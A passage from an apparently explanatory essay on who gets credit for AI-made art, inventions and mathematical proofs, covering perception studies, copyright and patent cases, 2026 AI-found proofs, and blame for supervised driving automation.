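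In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including rhythm, beauty and originality. Those who knew nothing about the authors rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. But regardless of who had written a poem, people told it was by an AI rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people told it was by a human.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, read all the poems and found the two kinds easy to tell apart. Davis' rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. It correctly sorts about 88% of the AI poems and the same share of the human ones. The poems were therefore indistinguishable only to these readers, about 90% of whom read poetry a few times a year or less, though the more experienced readers did no better. One of ChatGPT's imitations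 of Chaucer was a copy of the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, so anyone who attributed it to Chaucer was right.

Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand, and Davis agrees. Davis adds that most of the chosen poets weren't writing for a mass audience, and that Kipling or Frost might have done better against ChatGPT-3.5. The ratings are good evidence of what casual readers enjoy, but poor evidence that the model wrote as well as Whitman. They are also of little use for judging today's models, which may not default to the same rhyme schemes.

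*Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated artworks* found a similar pattern for pictures. Participants couldn't reliably tell AI images from images made by people, and they liked the AI images more.

### The penalty for an AI label

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest test of how an AI label affects readers' ratings of writing, with 16 experiments and about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that an AI had written a text lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to reduce this effect by changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human traits and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing worked reliably.

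In the last experiment, readers liked prizewinning short stories by human writers less if they believed that an AI had written them. The drop was almost exactly the same if they believed that a person had written them with an AI's help. Because humans wrote these stories, the drop can't be explained by the label drawing attention to real weaknesses in AI writing. That explanation remained possible in most of these experiments, where ChatGPT had written the texts.

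*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combines the results of earlier experiments on pictures. An AI label had a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning, such as how profound or skilful a picture seemed, and a small negative effect on feelings such as enjoyment. It also had a small effect on how people saw basic features such as colour, though only six studies measured this. The effect of the label varied a lot between studies and was weaker among younger people. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was also weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij warns that many of the studies presented the AI as an artist working alone, which is not how most artists use it.

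Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on what people are rating. A picture's colours are the same whoever made it, so if people rate them as less bright because of the label, the rating fails the cue test. But skill and authenticity concern how the work was made, and people reasonably admire a freehand drawing more than an identical tracing. For pictures, the label had its largest effect on judgements of this kind, so part of the penalty may be a sensible response to information about the author.

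People who rate a story lower because they think AI wrote it aren't necessarily less willing to pay to read it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half that ChatGPT had written it and let the rest believe it was Brown's. Before rating the story, participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. The two groups' offers of money differed by 0.2 cents, and they offered almost the same amount of time. But those who thought ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower.

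Even the 37% who said they would pay more, or would have paid more, for a human's story did not actually pay more. However, the sums were small, and participants had already read half the story when they made their offers. The label might matter more when someone is choosing which book to open.

### Who gets credit for an AI portrait

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred portrait that a machine-learning program had generated, for $432,500, after estimating it at $10,000. Christie's advertised the portrait as "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer whose published code Obvious appears to have reused with few changes.

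In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) turned the case into a vignette study. In the story, an artist takes an algorithm written by a technologist and trains it on pictures made by a crowd of people, and a curator chooses the final work. Some participants read a version that described the AI as the artist's tool, and others read one that described it as an artist in its own right.

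People who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist more responsible for the work, and the human artist less. When participants divided about $400,000 among the four human parties, those who had read about an AI artist also gave less to the human artist and more to the technologist. The human artist still ranked first under both descriptions, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

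Readers seem to have reasoned that if the machine did the creative work, whoever built it deserves more credit. Talk of machine agency may therefore take credit from only some of the people involved. Obvious' publicity, which said that an artificial intelligence had "managed to create art", could have strengthened Barrat's claim to a share.

The experiment's second description used human-like language for the AI, but it also had the AI take independent actions. Someone who believes that a program made more of the decisions has a good reason to give its user less credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effect of those actions from the effect of the language. In real cases, the people who describe the process often have something to gain from how they describe it.

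### Art without an artist

People can give an AI some responsibility for a picture without calling it an artist. Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, asked about the picture and its maker separately. Participants read about a person or an autonomous robot that either decided to make a painting or knocked over some paint while cleaning a studio. The result looked like an abstract painting in the first experiment (254 participants) and a fairly realistic landscape in the second (257).

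Participants then rated how far they agreed that the painting was art and that an artist had made it. They were slightly less willing to call the abstract painting art when the robot had made it than when the person had, by 0.33 standard deviations, but the landscape showed no significant difference. They were much less willing to call the robot an artist than the person, by about 1.2 standard deviations in both experiments.

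Intention explains part of this. Participants who thought that the maker wanted and intended to make a painting were more willing to call it an artist. They were also more willing to call the painting art, but this link was weaker, and participants counted even some accidental paintings as art. In the abstract version, participants gave the robot only middling ratings for wanting and intending to paint, although they had just read that it "decides to create a piece of art". Many people apparently don't accept that a robot has an intention just because they read that it does, which is a reason for caution about the blame experiments that described an AI's decisions in similar words.

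The study also helps explain how people can enjoy AI pictures and still deny that AI is creative. Someone who believes that only an artist can be creative will not change their mind when the pictures improve. Some of the 37% in YouGov's poll who rated AI as less creative than humans may hold this view.

### What creativity tests measure

Psychologists usually measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In the alternative uses test, people list uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Scorers count the ideas and the categories they fall into, and judge how unusual each idea is.

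The divergent association task is quicker and needs no human scorer. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer takes the first seven valid words and looks up each one in a model that represents words as vectors, based on which words appear near each other in a large body of text. The score is the average distance over all 21 pairs, multiplied by 100:

score = (100/21) × Σ (1 − cos *θ*),

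where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors in a pair. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, so the angle between them is small and the pair adds little. "Cat" and "treaty" add more.

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several language models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead. The models tested are now old, so the comparison doesn't show where the best current models would rank.

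A high score on the task is also weak evidence of creativity in a machine. Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random, raised its score. A program that picked nouns from a dictionary at random would probably do well too. The task works for people because they find it hard to escape their own associations, but a computer can pick unrelated words without having any ideas.

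The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Divergent-thinking tests don't establish either kind of novelty, since a model asked to list uses for a brick may have been trained on thousands of such lists. They also don't measure whether an idea is worth anything, whether its maker can develop it into a finished work, or whether the maker meant something by it. People deciding who is an artist seem to care most about whether the maker meant something by the work.

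Scoring one work at a time also hides any loss of variety across works. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could get either one idea or up to five from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8% higher for novelty than those by writers without help. Writers who had scored low on the divergent association task gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

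Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, although the collection as a whole became less varied. A reader who sees only one story can't notice this. ChatGPT's poems were also too similar to each other. Davis found that all five of its imitations of Eliot contained the word "city" or "cityscape", which wouldn't stand out in a single poem. Readers who rated a few of these poems for originality had little chance of noticing the similarity.

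### Copyright requires a human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

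The appeals court based its decision on how the Copyright Act works, not on the quality of the picture or the power of the program. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. These rules make no sense for a machine. The court also remarked that machines have no minds and intend nothing, but its decision didn't depend on this, because even a machine with intentions would have no lifespan on which to base the copyright term.

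The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case without ruling on it, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court can still take up the question in a later case. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore overstates the effect when it describes the refusal as essentially applying the rule nationwide. The courts also didn't decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author himself.

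In a January 2025 report on copyright and AI, the Copyright Office concluded that with the systems then generally available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author of the output. Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, and the Office regards a prompt as an instruction that conveys the idea. One of its examples was a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The system filled in what the prompt left open, such as the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand that nobody had requested.

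According to the report, revising a prompt many times doesn't change this, because the user is in effect rolling the dice again. But a person can own what they add by hand, the way they arrange AI material, or a drawing of their own that remains visible in the output. The Office also left open the possibility that future systems will follow prompts closely enough to make the user an author.

### Allen's prizewinning picture

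Jason Allen is testing the Office's position in court. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in a digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He made it with the image generator Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts, and then altered it with editing software. The Office was willing to register his alterations if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He refused, so the Office rejected his application.

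Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, as Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough* explains. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde, although a machine had recorded the image, because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. Allen argues that his prompts involved the same kind of choice.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers reply that neither the effort Allen put into his prompts nor his choice among the results makes him the author. They say he supplied ideas and Midjourney produced the visual details. The comparison with a camera is weakest here, since Sarony could see Wilde's pose before taking the photograph, whereas Allen saw the details only after Midjourney had produced them. Still, a street photographer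 who takes 600 pictures and keeps one has copyright in a picture of a scene that nobody arranged. The difference in control is one of degree, and it is hard to say how much control authorship requires.

The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Even if the Office wins, the ruling might not settle the general question, because the Office's lawyers have asked the judge to defer to its findings about how Midjourney worked in 2022.

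Neither side's argument depends on how good the picture is. Winning the prize didn't help Allen, while a child's clumsy drawing is copyrighted as soon as it is on paper. In a 1903 case about circus posters, the Supreme Court warned that judges shouldn't decide the artistic worth of pictures. Copyright therefore fails the sensitivity test by design if the capability is making good pictures. It could still respond to other capabilities, because a user's claim to authorship would be stronger if the system followed detailed instructions exactly and weaker if it needed only a vague request.

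The Beijing Internet Court gave prompts more weight in *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu published it alongside a poem without permission. The court found that Li had made creative choices by selecting and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting them after seeing early results. It treated the AI as a tool, recognised Li as the author, and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70). Chinese courts must still find original choices by a person in each case before protecting an AI picture.

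### The same picture under three approaches

Suppose an illustrator, Ana, types "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" and keeps the first picture that appears. Later she starts again and writes 300 prompts, changing the angle, the light and the shape of the waves, and chooses one result. Finally she paints a fishing boat into it by hand and repaints the sky.

| Approach | One prompt | 300 prompts | 300 prompts and hand edits |
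|---|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office | Nothing | Nothing | The boat and the new sky |
| Allen's argument | Unclear | The whole picture | The whole picture |
| Reasoning in *Li v. Liu* | Probably nothing | Probably the whole picture | Probably the whole picture |

If a calendar company copies the finished picture without asking, Ana has a claim under all three approaches. If it copies only the lighthouse and the waves, she has a claim under the other two approaches but not under the Office's, even though she spent most of her time on those parts. Under all three, the lighthouse's beauty would not strengthen her claim, and the AI would not be an owner.

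The Office's approach stops Ana from controlling images that take little effort to make and that other people might generate by chance. But it gives her no copyright for 300 rounds of judgement, while a photographer may own the copyright in a snapshot taken in a second. The approach in *Li v. Liu* rewards that judgement, but it requires courts to decide how many choices are enough.

### An incentive to hide the AI's part

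If Ana tells the Office which parts the AI made, her registration covers only the boat and the sky. If she says nothing, she may get a certificate for the whole picture, because the Office relies largely on what applicants tell it. It learned of Midjourney's part in Allen's picture, which had become famous for winning the prize, but an unknown illustrator might have attracted no questions. Ana may also get better reviews if she keeps quiet, because readers and viewers rate work lower when it is labeled as AI-made.

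The law provides some deterrents. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. Lying about an important fact in an application is also a crime. If Ana sued the calendar company, its lawyers could demand her files and find the prompts. But most pictures never end up in court, and an examiner who can't tell AI images from human ones has little chance of catching her.

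However, disclosing AI use may hurt creators less than it seems. The Copyright Office has registered thousands of works made with AI, and Abel and Johnson's participants offered as much for a story with an AI label as for one without. People who did little by hand have the strongest incentive to conceal AI use, because they have almost nothing left to register after disclosing the AI's part.

The reasoning in *Li v. Liu* instead gives creators who expect to enforce a copyright a reason to keep and show a detailed record of their prompts and revisions, because that record is their best evidence of authorship. The US Copyright Office could encourage similar openness without protecting prompts by asking a random sample of applicants for their working files. It could then find out how someone made a picture without waiting for the picture to become famous.

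## Who gets credit for inventions and proofs found by AI

Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case over his program's picture, has also asked patent offices around the world to accept a machine as an inventor. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after filing, in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Thaler says his machine, DABUS (short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science"), devised a new kind of food container and a light beacon for emergencies.

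People who invent things with the help of a computer normally name themselves as the inventors on the patent application. But Thaler insisted that he had contributed nothing to either idea. In the US, he named DABUS as the sole inventor, signed the inventor's statement on its behalf, and filed a document transferring its rights to himself.

### What the courts decided about DABUS

In US law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Conception means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea must be specific enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build the invention without extensive research. For example, someone who only wants a container that is easier to grip has not conceived an invention, but someone who has worked out the exact shape of its wall may have.

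In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled that an inventor under the Patent Act must be human, so it didn't need to decide whether the AI system DABUS had conceived anything. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in US statutes normally means a human being, and the court found no sign that Congress meant anything else here. The Act also uses "himself or herself" for an inventor but not "itself", and it requires inventors to swear that they believe the invention is theirs. The court had already held that companies can't be inventors.

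The UK Supreme Court, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), also held that an inventor must be a human being. Under the UK statute, a patent can go only to the inventor or to someone whose right comes through the inventor, such as an employer. DABUS, a machine, had no rights to pass on. Thaler argued that he owned its inventions because he owned the machine, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court replied that this principle applies to physical property, not to inventions.

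Neither court decided whether a machine can come up with an invention. The Federal Circuit declined to consider "metaphysical matters", and the UK judges left it to others to decide whether the law should protect what machines produce by themselves. Both patent offices had accepted Thaler's account of the facts, so nobody investigated whether DABUS had worked alone. The rulings are therefore not evidence of what DABUS could do. The UK judges added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

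South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office checks only that the paperwork is in order. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the inventor must be human, but it let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

### The US Patent Office changes its guidance

In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance on inventions made with the help of AI. The office borrowed a test that courts use when several people claim to be joint inventors. To pass, a person must contribute significantly to the invention and do more than supply a trivial part of it or explain what the field already knows. Under the guidance, a person who passed this test could get a patent even if an AI had supplied the rest of the invention.

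The Office withdrew that approach in November 2025. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that an AI isn't a person, so one person working with an AI raises no question of joint inventorship. Examiners should ask only whether that person conceived the invention. The Office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas" but regards them as tools, however sophisticated.

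The comparison with laboratory equipment is strained, because a microscope doesn't propose solutions. The Office also relies on old cases in which inventors took ideas and advice from books or other people but still put the complete idea together themselves. When someone gives another person a finished solution, the one who gave it is the inventor.

As written, the new guidance is stricter than the old one, because a person who works with an AI must now have conceived the whole invention, not just a significant part of it. In practice it will probably be more lenient. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the administration has changed but the case law hasn't, and that the Office's new director wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. Courts don't have to follow the guidance and could still hold a patent granted under it invalid. Garg and Chagoya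 Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, still treated the guidance as current in March 2026.

### Mathematical results of 2026

No statute defines who counts as the discoverer of a theorem, so mathematicians have had to decide for themselves how to credit AI. They had little time, because AI settled several famous open problems in 2026.

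In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs, since the diagonals are longer. A large square grid gives nearly 2*n* pairs, and Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives somewhat more. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed *δ* above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1 + *δ*) once *n* was large enough. The model proved that this is false for some *δ*.

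Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). A person had posed the problem and people checked the proof, but the model found it and got the credit. Even De Toffoli and Duede, who are highly critical of AI proofs, write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved the conjecture.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns rules that turn some numbers into others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, *y* + *x*²). It leaves all areas unchanged, and another rule of the same kind undoes it by subtracting *x*². According to the conjecture, whenever a rule changes areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere,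 a rule of the same kind can undo it. One can check a counterexample by calculating the factor and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, and the more familiar determinant is *ad* − *bc*. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table using addition and multiplication, but the proofs establish that there are none for the permanent. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program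 that checks every step of a proof, as Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about prime numbers. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. Up to one million, it gives about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number, and at one million it can be at most about 550.

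Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that develop Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed the proof the next day.

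Few people had expected this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for the 2040s as recently as July, and for about 2035 just before the announcement. Some of the individual forecasts were out of date because many forecasters don't update them, but even an updated average would probably have been years too late.

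In a note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He had the idea of combining two techniques, one of them very new, that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the search towards a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then did more and more of the work, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, they needed to replace a device used in an older proof of a related result, because the device is hard to reproduce for whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led them to try a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested its length.

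This account is the main evidence about who did what, and Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude. An earlier attempt provides a partial check. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had found a new result about a related problem while trying. Claude wrote the paper on that result itself, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined it. By November, Claude had Alpöge's guidance, but it could also draw on a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which is where Alpöge's own timeline begins. The model may also have improved. Anthropic could test how much Alpöge's guidance mattered by giving the November model the August problem with the OpenAI result but without his ideas.

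The division of work was much clearer when Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude took eleven days and that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics except a one-line statement of the goal.

Commentators have credited the Riemann proof in different ways. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the two Lean organisations called it "Alpöge's proof" and congratulated him. Mowshowitz's title puts Claude first. Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) credits AI in its title and an employee "using an AI tool" in its summary.

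Who gets credit may also determine who receives the million dollars that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not yet decided who deserved the credit, according to IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想* (2026).

### Finding a proof and understanding it

The Clay Institute won't pay anyone for Anthropic's Riemann proof until mathematicians understand it. A computer check isn't enough under the institute's rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The institute would probably have waited anyway. It took about eight years to award the prize for Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, even though a human had written that proof for human readers.

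This time there is no readable paper. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that something isn't a proof unless people can share it, follow it and learn from it. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved. But mathematicians can now rely on the hypothesis in their own work, and the ordinary definition of proof is more useful because it reflects this. It is clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the hypothesis and that nobody yet understands the proof. Any Lean proof also still needs one human check, because Lean confirms only that the steps follow. Yates (2026),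 in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts have to check that the statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis.

In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for explaining, checking and simplifying proofs. By that standard, anyone who makes the Riemann proof clear enough for a student to follow will deserve a large share of the credit, no matter who found it.

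Some mathematicians now use Lean to claim a theorem before they can explain it. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, described this in September in connection with the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion, which OpenAI had just solved. A Lean file shows that its owner had a correct proof on a certain date, but not who found the proof or whether the owner understands it.

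STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 to test whether authors understand their papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

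The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. A limit of five papers per author evidently didn't keep the total down. The videos may help reviewers see which authors understand their work, though someone could read out a script that an AI wrote, and answers to live questions would be harder to fake.

A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar change for hiring, which Lance Fortnow describes in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026). Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them. A long list of recent papers would no longer count for much, because a candidate with a good model could produce one quickly.

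Neither the conference nor the hiring proposal requires anyone to establish who found a result. Authors meet the standard if they can explain an AI's proof and fail if they can't, even if they chose the problem and guided the model to the answer. This is a sensible way to choose a colleague who will teach and supervise students, but it is less fair to someone who is good at finding results with AI and poor at explaining them.

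### A chemist asks a model for a compound

Patent law has to address who found something, because the right to a patent begins with the inventor. Suppose a chemist, Mei, wants a drug that blocks an enzyme in a bacterium. She describes the enzyme to a model, which gives her the structure of a compound and a recipe for making it. She follows the recipe and tests the compound, and it works.

Mei's request stated only a goal, so she had conceived nothing when she typed it. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), the Federal Circuit held that to conceive a chemical compound, a person must be able to distinguish it from other materials, for example by its structure, and describe how to obtain it. The model's reply contained both the structure and a method for making the compound. Mei then made and tested it, but a person who only makes and tests someone else's complete idea isn't an inventor. If a colleague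 had emailed her the same structure and method, the colleague would have been the inventor.

Because the reply came from an AI rather than a colleague, Mei was the first person to have a definite idea of the compound once she had read and understood the reply. Under the USPTO's guidance, examiners should ask whether a person knew every feature of the claimed invention, and Mei did by the time she applied for a patent. Her lawyer could argue that she conceived the compound when she read about it, although this stretches the meaning of conception, since people don't normally become inventors by reading. The 2024 guidance included a warning that recognising the value of an AI's output was not necessarily enough to make someone an inventor, but the 2025 guidance does not. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the Federal Circuit expressly left open whether inventions that people make with an AI's help can be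 patented.

Mei would have a much better claim if she had changed the compound, for example by noticing that it would break down in the stomach and replacing one group of atoms to prevent this. She would then have formed the idea of the new compound herself, with the model's suggestion as a starting point.

If no person conceived the original compound, nobody can get a valid patent on it. The USPTO might still grant one by mistake, but a competitor could later ask a court to declare it invalid. US law lets the owner correct a patent that names the wrong inventor, but here there would be no right inventor to name. Keeping the compound secret wouldn't help much either, because a rival could buy the drug and analyse it. US drug law would keep generic copies off the market for about five years after approval, but a patent might have kept them off longer.

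Mei's work can therefore become less valuable to her as models improve. If a model's compounds usually need correcting, the chemist who corrects them is an inventor, but if the model is right the first time, there may be no inventor. Courts deliberately disregard capability when deciding whether an AI can be an inventor, but a user's chance of getting a patent still depends on how capable the model is.

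### The incentive to overstate the human part

Mei's company has a strong reason to claim that she guided the model to the answer. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so an examiner is unlikely to ask whether she did. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document the human contribution and to avoid naming AI systems in application materials. But a file that includes Mei's notes and omits the model's replies would be misleading.

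Inventors have to sign an oath or declaration, and knowingly signing a false one is a crime. But without the record of Mei's conversation with the model, it would be hard to prove that she didn't already have the structure in mind. Thaler said openly that he had contributed nothing, and he got no patent in the US or the UK.

AI companies have an incentive to credit the model when they announce a discovery, because a proof by Claude is better advertising for Anthropic than a proof by a talented employee. A company could describe the same collaboration as the model's achievement in a press release and as the employee's in a patent application. A court or a journalist could learn a lot by comparing the two.

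### Should only humans count as inventors?

The best argument for a human-only rule is that governments grant patents so that people will do expensive work and publish the results, and a model will work without that incentive. If it costs a few dollars to find a useful compound, the public gets little in return for up to 20 years of higher prices. A company with enough computing power might also claim thousands of compounds that no person had thought about. Under a human-only rule, a person must have had the idea, and a court can question that person about it.

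But finding a compound is usually a small part of the cost of a drug. Mei's company would have to pay for years of clinical trials whether the idea came from her or from a model, and it might not pay for them if rivals could copy the result. Thaler argued more generally that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure. The Federal Circuit called his policy arguments speculative and found no basis for them in the statute. That is a good reason for a court to reject them, but legislators can change the statute. The rule also rewards applicants who hide how much the model did.

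Legislators could answer most of these objections without calling a machine an inventor if they stopped requiring that a human conceived the invention. In 2021 the law firm Bird & Bird suggested borrowing a UK copyright rule that treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Mei could then describe the model's part truthfully and still get a patent. Germany's compromise over DABUS comes close to allowing this.

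Such a rule would make it easier to patent large numbers of compounds found with little effort, so legislators or courts would have to limit these patents in another way. Patent law already denies protection to anything that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If ordinary chemists routinely ask a model for compounds, courts could treat any compound it readily generates as obvious.

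## Drivers and doctors who supervise AI

Drivers and doctors often let an AI system do part of their work while they watch for its mistakes. Researchers can measure how often the system is wrong and how often the person watching it notices. When a mistake harms someone, jurors have to decide how much to blame the driver or doctor. We can compare their judgements with what the human supervisor and the system could do.

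### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering organisation, defines six levels of driving automation:

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road constantly and correct the system at once |
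| 3 | Drives in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, is Level 2, and Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4. The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. A very good Level 2 system still needs constant supervision, and it is harder to supervise than a poor one because its mistakes are rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

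*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the state shouldn't condemn a driver for failing to prevent an autonomous vehicle's crash if people typically lack the reaction speed and attention span to prevent one. This argument is most convincing for a driver who was watching the road and had a second to react, and less so for one who picked up a phone, because people can choose not to do that.

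### Whom people blame for a crash

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, wrote stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories only one driver made a mistake, for example when the main driver was on a safe course but the second took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants put more blame on the driver who had made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories both drivers made mistakes, the main driver by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to intervene. When one of these drivers was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that the public might react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that national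 rules might regulate the cars' safety better than jury verdicts.

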